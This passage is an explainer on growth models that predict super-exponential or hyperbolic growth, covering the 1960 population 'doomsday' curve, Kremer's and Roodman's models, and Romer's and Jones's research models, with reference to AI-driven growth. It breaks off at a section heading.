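# When growth models predict super-exponential growth, and what AI would have to do to bring it about

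## What super-exponential growth is and how growth models work

Economic growth is super-exponential when the growth rate keeps rising. An economy that grows 2% every year grows exponentially, and its output doubles about every 35 years. If it grows 2% one year, 3% the next and 4% the year after, it grows super-exponentially, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Researchers have modelled this kind of growth since 1960, at first to explain why the growth of world population and output sped up over thousands of years. More recently they have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could start a new acceleration. In most growth models, labour is the main input that investment cannot increase, and AI that could do people's work would remove that limit.

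### Two facts about past growth

Output per head in the United States has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes at the start of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reproduces his list of technologies that arrived in that time: electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors, and the internet. None of them visibly changed the long-run rate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gets 1.7% by starting in 1820, which includes the slower half-century before 1870. Economists watch the United States because it has long been at or near the technological frontier, so little of its growth comes from copying richer countries.

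By contrast, the growth rate of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. Davidson (2021) read these dates off Roodman's data in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. The first tenfold rise in the rate took some 6,400 years and the second about 500. Output doubles every 2,300 years at 0.03% annual growth and every 23 years at 3%.

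The ancient figures are rough. Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so the early output series mostly reflects population. McEvedy and Jones, whose population estimates scholars widely use, wrote that they had not "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Still, errors in the data cannot have created the acceleration. Growth of even 0.3% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1400 would have multiplied output several hundred trillion times, so average growth must have been slower than that. The exact dates and the smoothness of the rise between them are much less certain.

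The two records measure different things, since world output also grows when population grows and when poor countries catch up. A satisfactory model has to produce a growth rate that rises for millennia, followed by a century and a half of steady growth at the frontier.

### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

The growth rate of a quantity x is its change per unit of time divided by its level: g = (dx/dt)/x. One equation covers most of the cases that matter:

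dx/dt = c·x^(1+ε)

Dividing both sides by x gives g = c·x^ε. The exponent ε therefore measures how the growth rate responds to size: when x is 1% larger, growth is faster by ε%. To solve the equation, move the x terms to one side and integrate, which gives x^(−ε) = x0^(−ε) − ε·c·t, where x0 is the starting level. Writing g0 for the starting growth rate c·x0^ε, the solution for any ε other than zero is

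x = x0·(1 − ε·g0·t)^(−1/ε)

g = g0/(1 − ε·g0·t)

When ε is zero, size has no effect on the growth rate, and x grows exponentially at the rate c forever. When ε is negative, the denominator of g increases with time, so the growth rate falls. With g0 = 3% and ε = −0.5, it falls to 1.5% after 67 years. x still rises without limit, but only as a power of time.

When ε is positive, the denominator shrinks and reaches zero at t = 1/(ε·g0). At that date the growth rate and x itself are both infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and growth that heads towards one is hyperbolic. Take g0 = 3% and ε = 0.5, with rates compounded continuously:

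| Years from the start | Growth rate | Output as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 33 | 6% | 4 |
| 50 | 12% | 16 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 |
| 65 | 120% | 1,600 |

The singularity comes after about 67 years. Steady growth at 3% would have raised output only sixfold by year 60. For the first three decades, though, ordinary booms and recessions would make the two economies hard to tell apart, which is one reason short records provide little evidence of which kind of growth is under way.

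Some growth paths are faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic, and the equation above leaves them out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the general form dx/dt = f(x). The time x takes to grow from x0 to infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) over that range, so a singularity exists only if the integral is finite. The integral is infinite for f(x) = x·log(x), where the growth rate grows exponentially and x grows double-exponentially. For example, a growth rate that starts at 3% and doubles every 33 years passes 30% after about 110 years but never becomes infinite. A rate that rises by a fixed amount each period, from 10% to 20% to 30%, doesn't lead to a singularity either, so rising growth rates alone do not show that growth is hyperbolic.

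Hardly anyone expects real output to become infinite. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish growth rates that rise without bound from output that becomes infinite at a finite date. They note that basic physics rules out the second, as well as exponential growth that lasts forever. Either path can still describe an economy until land, energy or something else runs short. Ord adds a constraint on feedback loops. Each trip round a loop takes time, because a person or machine has to design the better machine, build it and put it to work. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date, so output stays finite as long as the gain from each trip is finite. Growth can still be super-exponential under this limit.

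### Why super-exponential growth need not be explosive

Explosive growth means that world output grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Davidson uses this threshold, as does *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which compares each year's output with the highest level of any earlier year so that recovery from a disaster does not count. The definition does not require the growth rate to be rising, and a growth rate can rise while still below 30%.

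An economy on a hyperbolic path with ε = 0.1 and initial growth of 2% a year grows 2.2% a year after 50 years and takes about 467 years to reach 30%. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach a similar result in a detailed model of the US economy, where slowly improving tasks hold back the rest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a draft of that paper in which AI leaves output 4% higher by 2040 and the growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

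Growth can also be very fast without being super-exponential. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, technology is fixed and investment adds AI workers as well as ordinary machines, so output settles at a constant growth rate. That rate exceeds 30% if an AI system that does one person's work costs about $15,000 and the economy saves at least a fifth of its output. A burst of automation over a few years could also push growth past 30% temporarily by raising the level of output, but the rate would then fall back. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) calculate that if machines replace labour but land stays fixed and earns 5% of income, the steady growth rate rises more than tenfold and then stops rising.

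### Production functions and capital

A growth model combines two kinds of equation. The production function gives output from the inputs in use, and the other equations describe how those inputs change. The commonest production function is the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A^η · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%, so 1% more capital raises output by α%. In competitive markets α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, historically about a third. With α at one third, doubling capital while labour and technology stay the same raises output by only 26%. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

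Capital changes according to

dK/dt = sY − δK

where s is the share of output that people save and invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Dividing by K shows that capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ. If labour and technology stand still, output rises more slowly than capital, Y/K falls, and eventually saving only just replaces what wears out. Growth then stops.

Growth would continue if output rose in proportion to capital. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, sets out this case, Y = AK, in which the economy grows forever at the constant rate sA − δ. With a saving rate of 20%, A of 0.25 and depreciation of 3%, that is 2% a year. Davidson considers an economy in which Y = K^α and α is greater than 1. Without depreciation, dK/dt = s·K^α, which is the earlier growth equation with ε = α − 1. In this simple economy, ε is positive exactly when doubling capital more than doubles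 output.

Real economies have several inputs, and the same test applies to them together. Returns to scale are constant if doubling every input doubles output, and increasing if output more than doubles. Whether growth feeds on itself depends on the returns to accumulable inputs, which are those that increase when output increases. Capital is accumulable in every growth model because part of any extra output is invested, whereas land is not accumulable. Labour is accumulable when extra food lets more children survive, but it stops being accumulable when richer parents choose to have fewer children.

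### Why ideas give increasing returns

Machines and workers alone give constant returns because a firm can double its output by building a second, identical factory and staffing it with equally skilled workers. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, pointed out that the firm does not have to invent the product again for the second factory. A design is nonrival, meaning that any number of factories can use it at once without using it up, whereas a machine or an hour of a worker's time can be used in only one factory at a time.

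Romer's example is a maker of hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte drive, and one factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory and another 100 workers double the output. If the firm had also spent 20,000 hours on the design instead of 10,000, the same factories could have made 30-megabyte drives. Doubling everything, including design work, therefore triples the storage produced. The 30-megabyte figure is invented, but the argument holds as long as better designs have some value. If returns to the rival inputs (here, factories and workers) are constant and better technology adds anything to output, returns to all inputs together are increasing.

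Roodman examined what happens if every input, including technology, grows out of reinvested output. Steady positive growth is then impossible except at special parameter values. Growth rates either fall until the inputs are shrinking or rise without limit. Increasing returns do not guarantee that growth will accelerate, because depreciation can outweigh reinvestment at first. In two of Roodman's simulations, population starts at 1, and the other inputs start at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The economy with the higher starting values stagnates for millennia and then explodes around 1800, while the other never escapes poverty.

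### The condition for acceleration

Research also has diminishing returns, because later discoveries usually take more work than earlier ones. Economists summarise this with r, the percentage rise in technology that a 1% rise in research input eventually produces. In every model of super-exponential growth, the outcome depends on whether the returns to all accumulable inputs together are large enough to outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

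If output rises by 1% and stays there, a constant saving rate means that capital eventually rises by 1% too, which adds α% to output. If research spending also rises by 1%, technology eventually rises by r%, which adds another η·r%. When α + η·r is greater than 1, the initial 1% rise leads to a further rise of more than 1%, and each round of growth is larger than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu derive this condition, with η = 1, for an economy in which machines do all the work.

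The Cobb-Douglas form makes the sum easy to compute because its exponents never change. This requires the strong assumption that the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. The elasticity measures how readily buyers switch from one input to another when relative prices change. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero, since extra wheels are useless without frames. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, so as machines accumulate beside a fixed workforce, each further 1% of capital raises output by less and less. If it is above 1, each further 1% raises output by more and more, and capital can eventually sustain growth without more workers. Most estimates for capital and labour today are at or below 1.

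Erdil and Besiroglu take an r of about 0.32 from earlier measurements of US productivity. If the workforce does not respond to output, capital's one third plus 0.32 comes to about 0.65, well below 1, so growth cannot accelerate by itself. If the workforce does respond, adding labour's two thirds raises the sum to 1.32. Accounting for land lowers it somewhat, but it stays comfortably above 1. For most of history, more food meant more people, so the workforce did respond.

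## Population and ideas, 1960 to 1993

In November 1960 three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, announced in the journal *Science* that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had gathered 24 estimates of past population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

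L = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here L is the number of people and t the calendar year. Roodman reads the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that the engineers were joking about the date. The equation fit the data well, with a typical error of 7%. The fit corresponds to an ε of about 1.01 in the growth equation of the previous section, so a population twice as large grew about twice as fast. Biologists usually expected the opposite, because animals in a crowded space compete for food. The engineers replied that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive.

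The predicted day, November 13, 2026, has now passed. A month before it, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that world population was still finite. The curve's growth rate equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so growth should have reached 2% in 1977 and kept rising. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half. Because population was already ahead of the curve in the 1960s, the total took decades longer than the growth rate to fall behind. Umpleby's 1987 update in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", reported that it was still ahead, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the same for 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence to around 2000. By 2020 the curve gave 27 billion people, while the actual population was about 7.8 billion.

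### A loop between people and ideas

The demographer Ronald Lee supplied an economic mechanism in 1988. In his model, as Roodman summarises it, output depends on population, technology and a fixed stock of natural resources. Higher output per head makes population grow faster, and a larger population makes technology grow faster. With the equations Lee chose, population and technology both grow double-exponentially, so there is no singularity. Lee also adopted the economist Ester Boserup's idea that crowding forces people to take up new methods. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, found this idea hard to reconcile with history. If hardship drives invention, rising incomes should have slowed it, but incomes and the pace of invention rose together.

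Kremer assumed, more simply, that each person has some small chance of having a useful idea, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas. Because ideas are nonrival, everyone can use all of them. This does not imply that more populous countries should be richer. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it can use what the rest of the world has invented. The relevant population is everyone an idea can eventually reach, even if it spreads slowly.

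The model has two parts. In the first, people work a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·L^(1−ω)

The exponent ω is land's share of income, and it measures how badly crowding hurts. Income per head is A·L^(−ω). If ω is one third, doubling the population without better technology cuts income per head by 21%. Kremer then adds the assumption of Thomas Malthus that population grows whenever income per head is above subsistence and shrinks whenever it is below. If this adjustment is quick, income stays at the subsistence level ȳ, and population is whatever technology can support:

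L = (A/ȳ)^(1/ω)

If ω is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/ω times as fast as technology.

The second part describes research:

dA/dt = δ′·A^φ·L^λ

Here δ′ is a constant, λ gives the effect of having more people, and φ gives the effect of existing technology on further discovery. When φ is below 1, a constant population produces ever slower percentage growth in technology. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ′·A^(φ−1)·L^λ. Replacing A with ȳ·L^ω, and dividing by ω to turn technology growth into population growth, leaves an equation in population alone:

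growth rate of L = (δ′·ȳ^(φ−1)/ω) · L^(λ − ω(1−φ))

The exponent on L plays the part of ε. Growth is hyperbolic when it is positive, and for φ below 1 that means

ω < λ/(1−φ)

The right-hand side is r, the returns to research. Each 1% rise in population eventually improves technology by r%, while crowding lowers income per head by ω%. If r is larger than ω, the extra people raise income above subsistence and population grows again, by more than 1%. This is the general condition from the previous section, with labour as the accumulable input.

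In Kremer's simplest version λ and φ both equal 1, which makes ε equal 1 whatever land's share is. This reproduces the 1960 hyperbola almost exactly, but a φ of 1 is optimistic. Roodman cites a φ of −2.1 from American data for 1930 to 2015. With that value and λ = 1, growth accelerates only if land's share is below 1/3.1, or about 0.32. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of land's share, since landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor economies did some work off the land. At exactly one third, growth narrowly fails to accelerate and is very close to exponential. At 20% ε is 0.38, and at 10%, the figure Kremer uses in an example that includes capital, it is 0.69. So even with research returns as poor as those of the modern United States, population growth would have accelerated under most plausible land shares. Nobody knows whether a φ estimated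 from modern data applies to preindustrial farming economies.

In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the other assumption, that better technology produced more people rather than richer ones. They compared countries before the industrial era, using differences in land and technology that did not result from population. Places with better land or technology had denser populations, but not noticeably higher incomes.

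The growth rate could also rise with population even if population had no effect on technological progress, provided that existing technology sped up further progress enough. Kremer calculates that with λ at zero and a land share of one third, φ would have to be about 4, which means that a doubling of technology would raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate rose nowhere near eightfold.

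### Kremer's two tests

Kremer first compared the growth rate of world population with its size, over 37 periods from one million BCE to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with growth 0.52 percentage points a year faster, with a standard error of 0.03. The two should be unrelated if technology advanced independently of population. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as it should if growth is proportional to size. When Kremer estimated the exponent ε from the data instead of assuming it, his estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he stopped in 1960 or 1980. Three other series of population estimates gave similar slopes.

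The second test uses geography. At the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. If people everywhere began with similar technology and similar density, the larger landmasses held more people, and they should have pulled ahead. Kremer compared the regions around 1500, just after Columbus, and also calculated the density his simplest model implies for each:

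| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered. The Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and had lost the skill of making bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population had no bearing on technology, the chance of the four regions that remained inhabited falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders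 Island included.

Both tests are weaker than these numbers make them look. The first depends heavily on recent centuries. Kremer's table shows population growing about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE, when there were 50 to 150 million people, but only about 0.03% a year between 1 and 800 CE, when there were 170 to 220 million. In the version that weights all periods equally, the relationship loses statistical significance from the second century, when Rome began to decline, until 1000, and again during the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Kremer answers that disasters average out over longer spans, and that giving long periods their proper weight makes the relationship significant at every date after 4000 BCE.

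Roodman objects that Kremer's statistical method ignores the lasting effects of shocks. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the population, which changes its growth in every later period. In Roodman's simulations, estimates of ε from Kremer's method scattered nearly three times as widely as those from a method that accounts for these effects. With the second method, ε for population is about half of Kremer's 1.03, so growth still accelerates, but much less sharply.

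The odds of 1 in 24 in the second test are correct only if every ranking would be equally likely when population did not matter. But larger landmasses also tend to have more plants and animals worth domesticating, which would produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect. The physiologist Jared Diamond argued in 1997 that a continent's shape matters too, because ecological barriers along Africa's north–south axis hindered the spread of innovations. With four or five regions, no statistical technique can separate these explanations. The model also fits the regions' densities less well than their ranking. To match the Old World's density, population growth in the model must rise by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, over six times the slope in the first test. Even then, the model gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. Kremer suggests that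 bad estimates for 10,000 BCE explain part of the gap. The comparison is evidence against theories in which technology advances at the same pace everywhere, but it provides little information about the value of ε.

### Fitting the history of world output

Roodman's own model, from 2020, replaces population with world output and builds chance into the equation. Informally,

growth rate of Y = s·Y^ε − δ + a random shock

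with a new shock at every instant. A shock that delays the invention of the wheel also delays everything that follows from it. Roodman fitted this to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and estimated ε at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In Kremer's formula, with λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, a land share of about 15% would give the same value.

Roodman then ran the fitted equation forward many times from 10,000 BCE. In one simulated history, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these runs. When the runs start from output in 2019 instead, the median date of the singularity is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that it never comes is about 1 in 10^69. This probability is calculated on the assumption that the equation is right, so it shows how strongly the equation implies an explosion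 but is very little evidence about whether one will happen.

Growth reaches 30% a year a few years before the singularity, at a median date of 2043 (80% range 2034 to 2065). Davidson also considered a variant anchored to the current growth rate, which has a median of 2082. Without random shocks, a path with an ε of 0.55 that reaches the singularity in 2047 would have been growing 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual output had doubled since 2000, which is less than 4% a year. If the same path starts at 3% in 2019, it reaches 30% around 2074. Most of the gap between the two medians therefore comes from whether one uses the fitted curve's current growth rate or the observed one.

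The equation fits poorly in the period with the best data. When Roodman used only the figures up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the projections. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each projection used all the data up to the previous date. From 1960 onwards, the observations move steadily lower in the projected range because growth has not sped up as the equation requires. If the equation were right, high and low observations would be scattered at random. Three very high observations in a row, followed by a run of low ones, suggest that something changed around the industrial revolution and again in the twentieth century.

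Part of the problem is that a single variable represents both population and income per head. The model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) has separate variables for technology and population, and it can produce thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a steep rise within two centuries.

### Separate jumps, and the quality of the evidence

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson instead described output over two million years as the sum of several exponential processes, each faster than the one before. All were present from the start, but the faster ones began too small to have a visible effect until much later. The growth rate is steady within an era and jumps when the next process overtakes the last, as happened with farming and industry. Hanson suggested that output in the next era would double in a matter of days. Roodman points out that a long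 enough series of such jumps would also lead to a singularity, so both readings have growth speeding up over the very long run. But on a hyperbolic path the growth rate should already be rising, whereas two centuries of steady growth are normal if growth comes in jumps. In that case, there are only two or three past jumps from which to guess when the next will come.

Whether population growth sped up during the farming era depends on the dates compared. Kremer calculates that population grew 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.073% a year from then until 1600, which looks like acceleration. But the same table gives growth of 0.12% a year from 1000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.06% over the following 1,500 years, which looks like a slowdown. The period before farming is also hard to fit to a smooth curve. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* stresses that technology advanced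 little over tens of thousands of years and that many foraging peoples kept stone-age techniques until they met the modern world. Kremer's model also predicts slow progress for a small population with few inventors, but it doesn't explain why farming, metalworking, writing and cities all appeared within the last 10,000 years.

Kremer objected that under theories with sharp breaks, most of history counts as stagnation, including the development of the wheel, the plough, the compass and Euclid's geometry. He tested for a break in 1800 and found none in the full sample. He did find one when he ended the sample in 1960, and he thought a burst of related inventions around 1800 was plausible.

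Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, re-examined the sources in 2020, including archaeological series that economists had not used. Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that the evidence for a steady acceleration before then is very thin. Most published estimates of ancient population were copied or adjusted from earlier ones, so their agreement to within about 30% is only weak evidence that they are accurate. The climate researchers whose error ranges Roodman uses put the uncertainty at 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BCE.

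The output data are worse, because there are few estimates of income per head before 1500. To fill the gaps, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. In the resulting series, world income per head drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. Shifting all the early figures up or down by their full error range keeps the median singularity date between 2043 and 2050. That check covers errors that all run in the same direction, so it can't show whether growth within the farming era was rising or flat, which is where the two readings differ.

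A feedback between people and ideas explains, with few assumptions, why growth rose over the very long run. The claim that the same equation held throughout, with a single value of ε, is much less certain, and the forecast dates depend on that claim.

### The objection that output cannot be infinite

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the system is approaching a change of regime, where something the model left out begins to matter. Some readers instead ignore any equation that predicts infinite output, because infinite output is impossible.

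Roodman lists three such omissions. Real innovations come in steps and take time to spread. People change what they save, invest and consume when circumstances change. And production draws on energy and natural resources. The time lag alone is enough to stop growth from reaching infinity in finite time, as Ord's argument about feedback loops implies. Li and colleagues prove this for a model in which AI automates AI research. With any fixed delay before an improvement goes into use, technology in their model grows only double-exponentially. Natural resources could even reverse growth. When Roodman added a slowly renewing stock of resources that production uses up, the economy in his model took off, exhausted the stock and collapsed to nothing.

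Explosive growth would also begin long before output became infinite. On a hyperbolic path with an ε of 0.55, the growth rate rises from 3% to 30% while output rises about 66-fold. That is a smaller expansion than the one between 1820 and 2019, when world output rose about a hundredfold. To prevent explosive growth, a physical limit would have to take hold before output had risen 66-fold. A limit might take hold that early, but the impossibility of infinite output is not evidence that it will.

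The 1960 curve described population growth fairly well until one of its assumptions stopped being true. Growth slowed because richer families had fewer children, not because food or space ran short. More output then stopped producing more people, which broke the feedback loop behind the acceleration. Kremer's fuller model includes this change. In that model, population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually grows faster than population, incomes rise, and birth rates fall well before the singularity. Any forecast of 30% growth in 2043 assumes that the loop is working again by then, and the historical data don't show what would restart it.

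## Endogenous growth and its exact parameter values, 1986 to 1999

After richer families stopped having more children, growth at the frontier settled near 2% a year. The standard growth models of the 1950s and 1960s reproduced steady growth by assuming that technology improved at a constant rate that nothing in the economy could change. That rate alone determined how fast income per head grew in the long run. Solow's *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994) credits Paul Romer's 1986 article, among others, with reviving the subject. Romer's *The Origins of Endogenous Growth* (1994) describes the aim of endogenous growth theory as explaining growth by what happens inside the economy. The growth rate should depend on how much people save, study or spend on research, so that a tax or a subsidy might change it permanently.

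### Growth from capital alone

The simplest of these models use the case Y = AK from the first section, in which output is proportional to capital and growth never stops. In 1962 Marvin Frankel had proposed a reason for that proportionality. Firms learn from using new machines, and other firms copy what they learn. As Davidson sets out the model, each worker's effectiveness B depends on capital per worker:

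Y = A·K^α·(B·L)^(1−α), with B = (K/L)^γ

Substituting B into the production function gives capital a total exponent of α + γ(1−α). The α is the direct effect of having more machines, and γ(1−α) is the spillover from learning. If γ is exactly 1, the two add up to 1, labour cancels out, and Y = AK.

With a constant workforce and no depreciation, capital follows the growth equation from the first section, with ε = (1−α)(γ−1). Growth is therefore hyperbolic if γ is above 1, and its rate falls toward zero if γ is below 1. Davidson asks why doubling capital per worker should make each worker exactly twice as effective (γ = 1), rather than 1.9 or 2.1 times. Setting γ to 1 also has the odd implication that extra workers add nothing to output.

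If γ were slightly above or below 1, growth would change only slowly. With α at one third, growth that starts at 2% a year would, after 150 years, reach 2.5% if γ is 1.1 and fall to 1.7% if γ is 0.9. American growth fluctuates enough that either path would be hard to tell from steady growth, so a record that looks steady is weak evidence that γ is exactly 1.

Kenneth Arrow's model, also from 1962, makes learning depend on total capital instead of capital per worker, so B = K^γ, with γ below 1. Labour no longer cancels out, and income per head grows at n·γ/(1−γ), where n is the growth rate of the workforce. If γ is 0.5 and the workforce grows 1% a year, income per head also grows 1% a year. Growth in Arrow's model doesn't depend on γ having an exact value, but it stops if the workforce stops growing.

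Robert Lucas proposed in 1988 that skills, not machines, drive growth. In his model, people who know twice as much learn twice as fast, which is another exponent of exactly 1. It is also hard to see how one person's skills could grow exponentially within a lifetime. The difficulty goes away if "skills" means humanity's accumulated knowledge, but then growth should depend on the number of people doing science, and Lucas's equation includes only the fraction of time people spend learning.

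### Romer's model of research

Aghion and Howitt (2008), in *Product Variety*, explain that economists turned to models of innovation because AK models failed to give a convincing account of long-run growth or of how poor countries catch up. In Romer's 1990 model, firms pay for research because they expect to profit from the designs. Since a design is nonrival, perfect competition would push the price of a product down to the cost of making one more copy, and the inventor could never recover the cost of the design. Firms therefore need some monopoly power, for example from a patent. The research equation is

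dA/dt = δ′·L_A·A

where L_A is the number of researchers. (Romer measured their human capital instead of counting heads.) In the notation of the previous section, λ and φ are both 1. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ′·L_A, so if a million researchers produce 2% growth, two million produce 4% for as long as they keep working. Romer concluded that markets put too little human capital into research, and that joining world markets would raise a country's growth rate.

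But the number of researchers has not stayed constant. If it grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and technology grows double-exponentially. Had the number of researchers risen 4% a year from 1950, growth of 2% would have become about 14% by 2000. Instead, as Young (1998) observed in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, growth in the rich countries stagnated or declined after the Second World War while their research effort rose.

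### Jones's model and the returns to research

In 1995 Charles Jones kept Romer's account of research but dropped the requirement that φ equal 1. The equation has the same form as Kremer's:

dA/dt = δ′·L_A^λ·A^φ, with φ below 1

Two opposing effects determine φ. Earlier discoveries provide tools for later ones, which raises φ, but people tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers it. A φ between 0 and 1 means that past discoveries still help current research on balance. A λ below 1 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work.

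As before, the growth rate of technology is

g_A = δ′·L_A^λ·A^(φ−1)

Suppose the number of researchers grows at the rate n. Then L_A^λ grows at λ·n, while A^(φ−1) shrinks at (1−φ)·g_A. The growth rate is constant when these cancel, which happens when

g_A = λ·n/(1−φ) = r·n

Here r is the returns to research, λ/(1−φ). In Kremer's model, growth could accelerate only if land's share stayed below this same value. The economy moves towards the growth rate r·n from any starting point. When technology grows faster than r·n, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, so growth slows. When technology grows more slowly, the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty, so growth speeds up.

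If λ = 1 and φ = −2, then r is one third, and technology grows 1.33% a year when the number of researchers grows 4% a year. Better technology also raises the return on investment, so capital rises too, and income per head grows η/(1−α) times as fast as technology. With η = 1 and α = one third, income per head grows 2% a year, about the American rate.

If the number of researchers doubles overnight and then keeps growing 4% a year, technology growth jumps to 2.67%, but falls to 1.8% after 17 years and 1.4% after 50, and eventually returns to 1.33%. In the long run, technology is 26% higher than it would have been. In Romer's model, the same doubling would raise the growth rate permanently. If the number of researchers instead stops growing, technology growth halves within 25 years and continues to fall towards zero.

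| | Constant number of researchers | Number of researchers growing at a steady rate n |
|---|---|---|
| φ below 1 | Growth rate falls towards zero | Growth rate settles at r·n |
| φ exactly 1 | Steady growth; more researchers mean a higher rate | Growth rate rises exponentially, without a singularity |
| φ above 1 | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth, with an earlier singularity |

Economists call Jones's model semi-endogenous because people in it choose how much research to do, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Research subsidies therefore raise incomes without permanently changing their growth rate. This fits Jones's observation that growth in several rich countries stayed stable for decades despite large changes in their tax systems. Economists still build on the approach. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026),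 greater research intensity also raises income levels but not long-run growth.

### The criticism of exact values

Solow said of models with exactly constant returns to capital that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck" (quoted in Dalgaard and Kreiner, *Endogenous Growth*, 2003). Jones made the same criticism of Romer's model of research in *Growth* (1998). The model requires past discoveries to raise the productivity of current research by one precise amount, and nothing in it explains why they would.

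In 2007, Jakub Growiec proved that in a wide class of models, steady exponential growth always requires some condition that typical parameter values do not satisfy, and that adding more complicated equations does not remove this requirement. The intuition is that exponential growth means something increases in exact proportion to its own size, so an exponent somewhere in the model has to equal 1.

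Jones's model also needs an exact condition, which is that the population grows exponentially. Jones defended this assumption by pointing out that people reproduce in proportion to their number. That is a better reason than anyone has given for a φ of exactly 1, and world population did grow roughly exponentially during the twentieth century. The model also assumes that φ stays constant, but Davidson notes that if φ drifts between −3 and just below 1, the growth rate varies without heading to zero or infinity.

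An exact parameter value is plausible if there is an independent reason for it. The replication argument from the first section, in which a second identical factory doubles output, justifies constant returns to the rival inputs taken together. But endogenous growth models need constant returns to capital or knowledge while the number of workers stays the same. The replication argument doesn't justify this, because a second copy of a known theorem adds nothing to knowledge.

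Dalgaard and Kreiner reply that φ need not equal 1 at every level of technology. Growth can continue with a constant population as long as the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can sustain approaches some positive number as knowledge accumulates. Whether it does depends on how easily existing knowledge can replace researchers. In their example, growth continues without population growth if the elasticity of substitution between knowledge and researchers is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. They doubt that anyone will ever measure this elasticity. They also ask why new information should become useless for finding further ideas just because people already know a great deal.

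The question is fair, but their answer still requires an exact value, just in a different place. They set aside the possibility of explosive growth before deriving the result, and once knowledge is abundant, new knowledge in their example again rises in exact proportion to old knowledge. An elasticity above 1 also has the strange implication that discoveries would continue, at a lower rate, even without researchers.

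### New products that dilute research

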